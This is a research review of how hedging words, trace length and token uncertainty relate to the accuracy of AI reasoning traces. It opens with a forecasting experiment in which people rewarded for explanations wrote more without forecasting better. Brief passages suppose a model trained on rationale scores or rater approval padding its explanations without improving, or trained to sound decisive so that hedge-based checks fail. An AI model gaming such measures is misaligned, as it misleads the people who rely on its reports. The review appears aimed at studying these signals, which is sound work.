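Ratings counted towards some of the writers' scores. In the same season, the organisers assigned about 2,000 forecasters to be judged on their accuracy, their process or both. Half of the process score came from the ratings. The other half came from activities such as updating often and posting links, which the organisers chose because these activities had predicted accuracy in the first three seasons.

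Everyone in the experiment received the CHAMPS KNOW training. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues included only forecasters who wrote enough rationales, and the table shows averages for that group.

| Judged on | Words, working alone | Accuracy, working alone | Words, in teams | Accuracy, in teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46 | 0.01 | 54 | 0.21 |
| Both | 58 | 0.09 | 68 | 0.22 |
| Process | 62 | 0.00 | 73 | 0.18 |

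Within one season, people judged on process wrote about a third more than those judged on accuracy, and their forecasts were no better. The four-season regression shows 21 extra words and a gain of 0.04, but it partly compares these forecasters with people from earlier years, so the comparison within one season is fairer.

The organisers' analysis suggests that judging people on process made their forecasts slightly worse. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.28 for the group judged on accuracy, 0.33 for the group judged on process and 0.30 for the group judged on both. The gap between the accuracy and process groups widened over the season, perhaps because people judged on accuracy were freer to drop advice that wasn't working.

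The rationales did change in the direction the checklist encouraged. After adjusting for length, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues estimate that process accountability raised the comparison-class score by 0.02, as much as training did. The reward raised the language measure that was most closely linked to accuracy in ACE, but it did not make the forecasts more accurate.

Readers gave higher ratings to tips from people judged on process than to tips from people judged on accuracy. Tips from the process group prompted an update 10.6% of the times they were shown, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. But the average update improved the reader's forecast by about the same amount for both groups. The difference in ratings disappeared once the organisers adjusted for length and for how many checklist items the writers said they had used.

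A feature of an explanation can predict accuracy because careful forecasters produce it as they work. For example, they look up past cases to choose a probability, then mention those cases in the explanation. Someone who expects a reward for mentioning past cases can add them after choosing the probability. The explanation may look the same even though the past cases did not affect the forecast.

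The correlation can persist despite this, which makes the problem hard to spot. Within every group in the experiment, people who reported using more of the checklist were still more accurate. An organisation that saw only this correlation might decide to reward checklist use more heavily, even though the group with the strongest incentive to use it did worst.

The same risk applies to AI systems. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* uses CHAMPS KNOW to score rationales written by AI forecasters. Using the scores only to describe how the rationales differ creates no incentive to write for the score. But if developers trained a model to raise that score, or to please human raters, the model might learn to write longer explanations with more facts and quotations without forecasting any better.

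The group judged on both accuracy and explanations wrote longer rationales than people judged on accuracy alone, and the organisers found no significant difference in individual accuracy between the two groups. Scoring explanations probably does less harm when accuracy also counts.

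## Words of doubt in AI reasoning on exam questions

On Good Judgment Open, the better forecasters hedged more, but when AI models work on exam questions, traces with more hedging tend to end in wrong answers. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, August 2025), an early study of this pattern, tested DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models answered 4,428 mathematics problems from a benchmark called Omni-MATH and 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. The researchers then calculated a hedging rate for each trace:

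Hedging rate = sentences with at least one hedge / all sentences

If 30 of a trace's 200 sentences contain a hedge, its hedging rate is 15%. The broad list of hedges includes "perhaps", "might" and "it seems that", but also "would", "often" and "mainly", so "this would give x = 3" counts as hedged even though it expresses no doubt.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Correlation between hedging rate and correctness | Rough AUROC |
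|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mathematics | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Humanity's Last Exam | 9.2% | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.54 |

The last column gives the AUROC implied by each correlation, assuming normality and treating less hedging as a sign of a correct answer, and even the highest AUROC is low.

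The correlations are smaller on the exam partly because fewer than one answer in ten was correct, and a correlation with a yes/no outcome shrinks when one outcome is rare. If hedging had separated right from wrong answers equally well on both tests, DeepSeek-R1's correlation would still have shrunk from −0.24 to about −0.15. The rest of the drop suggests that hedging was less informative on the harder questions.

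The kind of question helps explain why the link between doubt and accuracy runs in a different direction here than on Good Judgment Open. An exam question has a known answer that a good enough solver can establish, so remaining doubt often means the solver hasn't established it. With a question about the future, even the best forecaster should usually be unsure, and someone who says 20% and explains the doubt may be making the best possible judgment. The Brier score gives credit for that, while an exam answer is only marked right or wrong.

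### Words that go with errors

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also took each common word separately and divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the model's average accuracy on that test. A value of 1 means that traces with the word were as accurate as the average. Averaged over both models and both tests, the lowest values were 0.59 for "complexity", 0.67 for "guess", 0.70 for "stuck" and 0.72 for "hard". The values varied a lot between models. In mathematics, "guess" had a value of 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1, so about 30% of its traces with that word were correct, compared with 72.5% of all its traces. For Claude the value was 0.80, or about 55% correct.

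No word predicted correct answers as well as words of doubt predicted errors. Only "so" was associated with higher accuracy for both models on both tests, and that could easily be chance. Words such as "therefore" and "equation" were also associated with higher accuracy on average, but the researchers attribute this to the models being slightly better at the mathematical questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Doubt is probably the better signal because a trace can go wrong without running into any obvious obstacle, and it then reads as smoothly as a correct one.

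The researchers turned the result into a rule that marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five words most closely tied to errors. They evaluated it with the Matthews correlation, which is the correlation between a yes/no prediction and a yes/no outcome. The rule scored 0.31 on mathematics and 0.22 on the exam, while a cut-off on the confidence the models stated beside their answers scored 0.07 and 0.09.

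That comparison probably makes the rule look better than it is, because the researchers seem to have picked the words using the same traces they tested it on. Longer traces are also more likely to contain "guess" at least once. On mathematics, accuracy fell by about 6% for every extra 1,000 words from DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Claude, so some of the rule's success there may come from finding long traces. On the exam, length had no clear relation to accuracy, so it can't explain the result there. But the exam estimates for single words are imprecise. For Claude, the value for "stuck" was 0.81, with a margin of error of 0.32.

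The exam results also come from models that are now far behind. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) gives a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. At that score, the exam is about as hard for the model as Omni-MATH was for the two models of 2025, so hedging might be more informative now than it was in the earlier exam results. Later work has retested the link between hedging and errors with newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on other benchmarks, so it doesn't settle how informative hedging would be on this exam today.

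### Right and wrong traces on the same question

Hard questions could cause both the hedges and the errors. The typical hedging rate was about 10% on mathematics and 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, so the models hedged more on harder questions. If difficulty were the whole explanation, hedging would indicate only how hard the question was.

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ruled out this explanation by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. They had each reasoning model answer every question from a set of mathematics, science and programming tests 100 times, and excluded the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they calculated how much more often certain words appeared in the wrong traces than in the right ones, then averaged the differences.

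The researchers report these averages for two smaller models trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. In both, wrong traces more often contained hedges such as "perhaps" and "might", and what the researchers call thinking markers ("however", "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm"). The wrong traces were also longer, but the researchers divided the counts by length, so length alone doesn't account for the difference.

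Tetlock's foxes, the more accurate forecasters in his research, also used "however" often. But in an AI's reasoning the word may only mark a failed step, and reasoning with many failed steps is more likely to end in a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from these markers whether an answer was correct. It reached F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for the two models. An F1 score combines the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct with the share of correct answers that get that label. These scores don't show how much the markers add, because F1 also depends on how often the model is right. If 76% of a model's answers were correct, labelling every answer correct would also give an F1 of 0.86.

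### Trace length

If wrong traces are longer, length alone might be a warning sign. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six reasoning models on ten sets of questions. It compared length with the confidence each model stated when asked how sure it was.

The two measures were about equally good, with average AUROCs that differed by at most 0.03. They also contained different information. For the four larger models, the researchers put both measures on a common scale and added them, and the sum did better than either measure alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set.

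Length was a much weaker signal in the models before developers trained them to reason. The researchers tested three explanations for why the signal emerges with that training.

One is that harder questions need more steps. The researchers took 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty and found that length still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones among problems of similar difficulty. GPT-4o's ratings are a rough guide to what another model finds hard, but the finding agrees with that of Wang and colleagues, who compared answers to identical questions.

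Another possible explanation is that GRPO, a common training method, divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the answer's length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per word than a short one, which might teach a model to write more when it is going wrong. The researchers trained one small model with this division and again without it. The average AUROC for length was 0.56 before training, 0.585 after training with the division and 0.59 after training without it. The division is therefore not necessary for the effect, although both increases are small.

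The researchers' preferred explanation involves forking tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a forking token tends to appear where the model gives substantial probability to several continuations. Many forking tokens are words of doubt, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait". In the reasoning models, longer traces tended to contain more forking tokens, with a typical rank correlation above 0.8.

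For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, trace length had an average AUROC of 0.73 over the ten question sets, and counting the 50 most uncertain tokens gave 0.74. Counting only the most useful token gave 0.72, and on seven of the ten sets that token was "maybe". The researchers chose the best token after seeing the results, so 0.72 is slightly too high. Still, counting "maybe" would have worked nearly as well as measuring the length of the trace.

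These are raw counts, whereas the hedging rate is a share of sentences. The count of "maybe" rises mostly because the trace gets longer, so it gives largely the same information as the length. Their close relation doesn't show whether doubt makes traces longer or longer traces just contain more of every word.

All six models came from the Qwen2.5 family, so the figures may not hold for other models. Length was also less informative on questions the models usually got wrong, which is consistent with its failure on Humanity's Last Exam.

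For human forecasters, the length of a rationale was unrelated to the accuracy of the forecast. The length of a model's reasoning trace may be more informative because it partly reflects how much work the model did before answering.

### Comparing doubt with checking

A "maybe" that leads to a careful check should be less worrying than a "maybe" that the model never returns to. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, built a measure on this idea in April 2026. It compares the number of hedges in a trace with the number of words about checking, such as "recheck" and "verifying":

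Hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

Adding 1 avoids division by zero when a trace contains no checks. A high ratio means a lot of doubt and little checking.

Models express doubt in different ways, so each one gets its own word lists. The researchers asked four language models for words that signal doubt or checking and kept those the models agreed on. They then used software that compares meanings to find similar phrases in 90 traces from each model they tested. They didn't need to know which answers were correct, but they had to choose by hand how similar a phrase must be to be included. Changing these similarity cut-offs by up to half moved the ratio's AUROC by as much as 0.13.

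The full SELFDOUBT score also uses the confidence that the model states with its answer. To combine the two, the researchers standardize each across the model's traces:

Score = standardized confidence − standardized ratio

Suppose a model's traces have an average ratio of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its stated confidence averages 85% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The model writes two traces, each with six hedges and a stated confidence of 90%. One trace has two checks, so its ratio is 6/3 = 2.0 and its score is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5. The other has 11 checks, so its ratio is 6/12 = 0.5 and its score is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. With a cut-off at zero, a user would accept only the answer with more checking.

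Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions covering science, general reasoning and academic subjects. Four models supplied full reasoning traces, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied only summaries. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Measure | All models | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
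| Trace length plus stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Agreement in meaning among ten answers | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

SELFDOUBT did significantly better than stated confidence and better than generating ten answers to see whether they agree, which takes about ten times as much computation. Overall, it did not do significantly better than the sum of length and stated confidence. It did significantly better on full traces, but the sum was slightly ahead on summaries. A user who already has a model's stated confidence may therefore gain about as much from the length of the text as from its hedges and checks.

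The comparison also leaves out a plain count of hedges, so the ratio could be working mainly because of the hedges in its numerator, with the checks contributing little.

The most practical result is that 96.1% of traces without a single hedge led to a correct answer. These made up 1,384 of the 5,455 traces. Accuracy over all traces was about 80%, which implies about 75% for traces with at least one hedge.

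One of the researchers re-examined the 54 wrong answers from hedge-free traces and attributed 46 to faulty answer keys, grading mistakes or ambiguous questions. Counting those 46 as correct would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. But the researcher didn't check the 1,330 answers marked correct for the same faults, so this correction could only raise the figure, and the original 96.1% is safer to use.

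The hedge-free test applies more often to some models than to others. More than half of the summaries from Claude and Grok had no hedges, compared with 4% of traces from a small Qwen model. Only seven of Gemini's summaries had no hedges, and four of the seven answers were correct. Summaries are harder to interpret than full traces because shortening a trace may remove words of doubt.

The test could also stop working if a model's style changed. Training a model to sound decisive would produce more traces without hedges, but it wouldn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this, and that their results cover only multiple-choice questions.

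### Measuring uncertainty without words

Some methods avoid the problem of style by using the probabilities behind the words. Before producing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

Entropy = −Σ p log p

If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. A model can therefore have high entropy at a point where the text contains no hedge.

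In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy and two related measures through each reasoning trace. They summarised each measure by its averages near the beginning, middle and end, its overall slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They trained a classifier on traces with known outcomes to predict which others would end in a correct answer.

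The study tested five small models. The AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 on school-level mathematics problems and from 0.52 to 0.80 on logic puzzles, where two of the models were close to chance. Uncertainty fell over the course of both correct and incorrect traces, but it fell more steeply and less evenly in the correct ones. The way doubt changes along a trace may therefore be informative as well as the total amount, and a single hedging rate can't capture that change.

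For the best model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 using only the first 300 tokens of a mathematics trace. This might mean that errors start early. High uncertainty at the start could also reflect a difficult question, because the researchers compared answers to different questions rather than repeated answers to the same one.

Another approach is to have the model answer again from the same reasoning. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) added the words "The final answer is" to a completed trace and had the same model fill in the answer. The new answer matched the original for 87.6% of correct traces but only 24.7% of wrong ones. At those rates, if a model is right 70% of the time, its original answer would be correct about 89% of the time when the new answer matches and about 28% when it doesn't.

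Yu and colleagues combined this check with measures of token uncertainty along the trace. On five mathematics tests, the combination did slightly better than generating eight complete answers and counting how many agreed. Someone reading a trace can't do either from the text alone, because the check requires running the model again and the uncertainty measures require token probabilities, which Pandey and colleagues note that commercial services don't reveal for reasoning traces.

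### Hedges in final answers

Many users read only the final answer, where the absence of a hedge is much less reassuring. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) tested five models that anyone can download on 142 factual questions. Each question came in a complete version and a version with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

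Most wrong answers (75.3%) contained no hedge, with the share ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were still wrong more often (64.0%) than unhedged ones (40.2%).

Overall, hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. In about two-thirds of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, neither answer contains a hedge, so the wording gives almost no basis for choosing between them.

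Even for complete questions, 77.7% of wrong answers had no hedge, so the incomplete questions were not the main reason for this. When a question lacked a detail, the models requested it or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. Only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing detail or the model's assumption.

Several features of the study probably reduced the hedging it recorded. The researchers instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and they switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible. They also counted "likely" in the same category as a plain statement, so some answers counted as unhedged contained a mild hedge. The two people who coded the answers agreed only moderately at first, then perfectly after they reread the definitions and scored the wording again.

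These differences also prevent a direct comparison with the 0.75 that Pandey and colleagues found for the hedge-to-verify ratio. Traces may well be more informative than final answers, but showing this would require measuring hedges in both for the same models and questions.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

Even unreliable hedges would be useful if each had a stable meaning. If a model's answers containing "probably" were right 70% of the time on every subject, a reader could read the word as a 70% chance of being right.

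In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven sets of questions. They asked the models to express their confidence in words and calculated how often the answers with each phrase were correct. On one set of yes/no questions, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers and was right in 20 of them, or about 65%.

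When the researchers used these values to predict accuracy on new questions from the same set, the average error was about 8 percentage points. On a different set, it rose to about 18 points. The order of the phrases also varied between question sets, with a rank correlation of only 0.21, so a phrase that signalled more confidence than another in law might signal less in medicine.

The accuracy of answers containing a hedge mostly followed the model's overall accuracy on each question set. On an easy set, answers with "probably" were usually right because most answers were right. Much of the apparent link between hedges and accuracy therefore came from the difficulty of the subject.

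A hedge might reflect the model's own uncertainty even if it doesn't match the model's accuracy. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly and measured how often the new answers contradicted a sentence in its original answer. If two of ten new answers contradict the sentence, the model's confidence in it is 0.8.

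The pattern was similar, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 within a set of questions and 0.12 to 0.29 across sets, depending on the model. Hedges generally had more stable meanings in larger models, but the differences between hedges were no clearer.

Most of the models were fairly consistent about when they hedged, but much less consistent about which hedge they used. The order of the phrases looked more stable than in the earlier study, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for most models, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed for one small Qwen model.

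Both studies examined final answers from models that were told to express uncertainty in words, so unprompted hedges in a reasoning trace may behave differently. For final answers at least, a reader can't rely on a fixed table that turns "probably" into 70% and "possibly" into 40%. The reader would need to check any such table against the same model's answers to questions on the same subject whose correct answers are known.

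## Experiments that add or remove doubt from AI reasoning

Wrong reasoning traces contain more hedges than right ones, even on the same question, but that doesn't mean the hedges do any harm. A model may write "wait, maybe this is wrong" mostly when an attempt is failing, and writing it may still improve the chance of recovery. To find out whether hedging helps or hurts, researchers have to add or remove the doubt and see how the answers change.

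### Changes of mind in the middle of a trace

In 2025, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 highlighted traces in which the model wrote "Wait" and then re-evaluated its approach. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) examines how often such a shift in reasoning helps. The researchers trained three small models with GRPO and collected more than a million traces at different stages of training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the goal is to slide a car out of a crowded grid.

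GPT-4o labelled the traces, counting a shift only if a trace had both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a real revision, such as replacing one method with another. A "maybe" without a revision did not count, nor did unclear cases. On 20 test traces, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority view of human volunteers 18 times, though pairs of volunteers agreed only about 70% of the time.

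| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
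| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

In mathematics, traces with a shift were much less accurate than traces without one in every model. Much of this gap arose because shifts were more common on harder problems. When the researchers compared answers to the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 8 for the smallest Qwen model, from 38 to 8 for the larger one, and from 18 to 5 for Llama. The crossword result, which looks like an exception, was not significant after the same adjustment.

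The remaining gap doesn't show that changing course is a mistake, because a model may change course only after its first method has failed. The mathematics prompt also limited outputs to 750 tokens, so a model that switched methods halfway might have run out of tokens. That limit may have especially hurt DeepSeek-R1, which had done better on the harder Omni-MATH problems.

A change of mind might be more useful when a model is unsure, so d'Aliberti and Ribeiro looked separately at the fifth of traces with the highest average entropy. On mathematics problems, the smallest model's traces with a shift were 7 points less accurate than those without one in this group, and 23 points less accurate in the rest. After adjustment for the problem and other factors, shifts at high entropy had no clear effect on accuracy.

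### Asking a model to reconsider

The researchers then had a model answer each question twice, the second time with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

On a second attempt with a cue, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. A second attempt without a cue should change about as many answers in each direction, so chance can't explain the gain. Accuracy on crosswords rose by only 0.45 points, and the model still solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles.

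The doubt in the cue may not have caused the improvement, because the cue also told the model to work step by step, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did not test a second attempt with a neutral instruction. In smaller tests on mathematics, the cue raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 55.1% to 61.1% but lowered that of Llama 3.1-8B from 44.2% to 40.0%.

The gain was largest where the first attempt had high entropy. In the highest-entropy fifth of the smallest model's mathematics attempts, accuracy rose from 19.7% to 35.1%, compared with a rise from 35.9% to 41.8% in the rest. Part of this difference probably comes from selection. An attempt can have high entropy because the question is hard or because the attempt went badly, and in the second case a fresh attempt would tend to do better even without a cue. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for asking a model to reconsider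 only when entropy is high.

The regressions give mixed support for using entropy this way. In the main data, entropy did not significantly predict success on the second attempt once the researchers adjusted for the problem and for whether the first answer was right. In a smaller test with three differently worded cues, it did, and a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy more than doubled the odds of a correct second answer with each cue.

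### Why writing down doubt might help

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that written doubt has a function. They start from a failure they call silent divergence, in which a model makes a mistake but every later step still looks reasonable. No contradiction appears, so nothing prompts the model to go back.

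One example is a competition problem about boxes with a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23. Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without special training in reasoning, was still repeating the same identity at step 245. A version trained on traces full of doubt also started badly, but it recovered and solved the problem. The first model's text did show signs of trouble, since it kept writing that it needed "another approach", but it never found one.

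Kim and colleagues' formal argument treats reasoning as reducing uncertainty about the answer, measured by entropy. They assume that after a wrong turn, ordinary calculation reduces this uncertainty only if it happens to expose an error, while doubt can reduce it at any time. A model may have internal signs that something is wrong, and once it writes "is that correct?", those words become part of the text that shapes everything it writes next.

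They then prove that occasional doubt is enough. The average number of steps needed to bring uncertainty down to a chosen level has an upper limit:

Steps ≤ (starting uncertainty − target) / (chance of doubt per step × reduction per doubt)

For example, suppose uncertainty starts at 2.0 and the target is 0.5. If the model writes a word of doubt in 2% of steps, and each one lowers uncertainty by at least 0.1, the limit is 1.5 / (0.02 × 0.1) = 750 steps.

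The proof assumes that each expression of doubt lowers uncertainty by some minimum amount, which is the most controversial part of the argument. If a "wait" only leads the model to repeat itself, the reduction is zero and the formula gives no limit. The paper also defines uncertainty by the model's own predictions, which can assign very high probability to a wrong answer. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether doubt helps, because the theorem only explains how it could.

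### Inserting doubt into failed attempts

Kim and colleagues collected wrong solutions from two Qwen3 base models on three sets of mathematics problems. They cut each solution off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and had the model continue from there, either with nothing added or after a short inserted phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right."

The runs without a phrase matter because a model sometimes reaches the right answer just by trying again. After a cut at 90%, retrying alone almost never worked, but the phrases still rescued some solutions. The reported overall recovery rate with a minimal cue was around 15%. The exact wording made little difference, and a phrase that expressed doubt without telling the model to check anything also worked.

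However, every solution in the experiment was already wrong, so it couldn't measure how often inserted doubt makes a right answer wrong. If a model is right 70% of the time, correcting 15% of its failures adds 4.5 points to its accuracy. Making more than about 6% of its correct solutions wrong would outweigh that gain. The experiment also didn't include a neutral sentence of similar length for comparison, so part of the benefit could come from any interruption.

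When models express doubt spontaneously, they often haven't made a mistake. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 examine 320 traces from four reasoning models at points where the model questioned its work without any visible error. On average, the model had gone wrong in only 24.4% of these cases. "Wait" in a trace therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the previous step was a mistake.

They argue that such an unreliable alarm is still better than none, because nothing else would catch a silent error. Among reasoning models' traces that recovered from a wrong path and ended correctly, 22% to 35% of the corrections began with doubt alone. But that count leaves out traces in which doubt led the model away from a correct answer, so it can't show whether doubt helps overall.

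### Taking doubt away

Kim and colleagues also prevented two reasoning models from writing nine words, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check". Accuracy fell by around 10%. The models sometimes used substitutes, such as "hold on" for "wait" and "it's possible that" for "maybe", so the ban removed only some of the doubt.

To remove doubt more thoroughly, the researchers instructed each model to reason "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", collected its traces for 800 problems it still got right, and trained it on those traces. The table shows how many of the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, each model solved.

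| Model | Solved before training | Solved after training without doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |

All five models got worse, but two of them each solved only two fewer problems. The size of the largest drop, from 24 problems to 13, also depends on how the researchers sampled the answers. The 24 is that model's best result from three sampling settings. It solved 15 in the setting that always picks the most probable token. The researchers don't specify which setting they used after this training. If they used the most-probable-token setting, the fair comparison would be 15 with 13.

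The experiment also has no control group of models trained on 800 of their own ordinary traces, with the doubt left in, so the results can't separate the loss of doubt from other effects of the training, such as a habit of stopping early. Training also made human forecasters' writing less tentative, and their accuracy rose, but they had learned new methods, while these models were trained only to leave out doubt.

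In the opposite experiment, Kim and colleagues trained models on 800 traces that expressed a lot of doubt, using "wait" an average of 77 times each. Some Qwen models improved by a factor of up to 2.6, while other models became much worse. The traces came from stronger reasoning models, so the trained models could have learned better problem-solving from them along with the doubt.

### Changing the words to change the confidence

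Doubt might also affect a model's confidence in its answer. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence mainly by the probability the model gave its chosen option after reasoning, rather than by asking the model how sure it was.

LASSO identified the words and phrases associated with high or low confidence. The results were often counterintuitive. In one model, "perhaps" alone was associated with lower confidence, but "option perhaps answer" (the software had removed short words) was associated with higher confidence. Some phrases containing "hmm" and "wait" were also linked to high confidence, as were words with no obvious connection to doubt, such as "looking".

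The researchers then told each model to either use or avoid the phrases most closely linked to high confidence. The table shows accuracy and the calibration gap, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence.

| Model | Accuracy: no instruction | Accuracy: avoid | Accuracy: use | Gap: no instruction | Gap: avoid | Gap: use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
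| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 62.7% | 63.0% | 61.6% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 75.9% | 82.6% | 81.5% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.0% | 55.3% | 49.6% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 79.5% | 73.4% | 71.4% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 78.3% | 79.5% | 79.1% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27.4% | 50.1% | 29.7% | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 mini | 66.0% | 65.4% | 24.5% | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

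Avoiding the phrases raised accuracy in five models and lowered it in two. Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5 72B scored close to chance when given no instruction, which suggests a problem with the format of its answers. Phi-4 mini fell to about chance when told to use the phrases.

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases influence confidence and that encouraging models to use them makes the models more overconfident. The table doesn't support this well. If the phrases caused overconfidence, using them should widen the gap, but the gap narrowed in five of the seven models, much as it did when the models avoided the phrases. Any instruction about wording may have changed how the models worked.

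Besides listing phrases, one instruction told the model that it tended to be overconfident, and the other told it to use "confident and decisive language". An instruction that only listed the phrases to avoid barely reduced Nemotron's gap, from 0.415 to 0.404, while the full instruction reduced it to 0.334. For the DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen3, the shorter instruction worked almost as well as the full one.

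Banning words can lower a model's accuracy even when the words are chosen at random. When Ozaki and colleagues had seven models avoid randomly chosen phrases, accuracy fell in all of them, by 2 to 47 points. Kim and colleagues did not run this comparison when they banned "wait" and eight other words, so some of their 10% drop could come from restricting the model's vocabulary rather than from removing doubt.

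Confidence can also become more informative when the answers barely improve. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) made a version of DeepSeek-R1 reason for longer by adding "Wait," whenever it was about to stop early, then asked how confident it was. On factual questions, increasing the output from 16 tokens to about 220 raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but it raised the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84.

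Podolak and Verma suggest that longer reasoning brings out alternative answers, which then affect the model's stated confidence. GPT-4o-mini could predict errors almost as well from the trace alone. The experiment used 270 questions and one model. It tested longer reasoning rather than doubt itself, because "Wait," served mainly to keep the model going.

### Where the results conflict

The finding that shifts go with errors is compatible with the finding that inserted doubt rescues failed solutions. A model that changes method is usually having difficulty with the problem, and a prompt to reconsider can still help it. The two studies also define doubt differently. If a model writes "Wait, is that correct?" and then confirms its result, Kim and colleagues count this as doubt, but d'Aliberti and Ribeiro don't count it as a shift.

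Studies disagree about the effect of banning doubt words. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that suppressing words such as "wait" often improved results, and that the benefit tended to grow with the number of answers sampled per question. Models still checked and revised their work without these words. Asking a model to avoid them was unreliable and sometimes made "wait" more common.

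Differences between the bans may explain part of this. Kim and colleagues banned nine words, while *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) describes two other methods that ban 17 and 35. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that one of these, NoWait, can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy, although that paper promotes a competing method. A ban may do little harm if the model can easily check its work using different words, and more harm if the model needs the banned words for ordinary steps.

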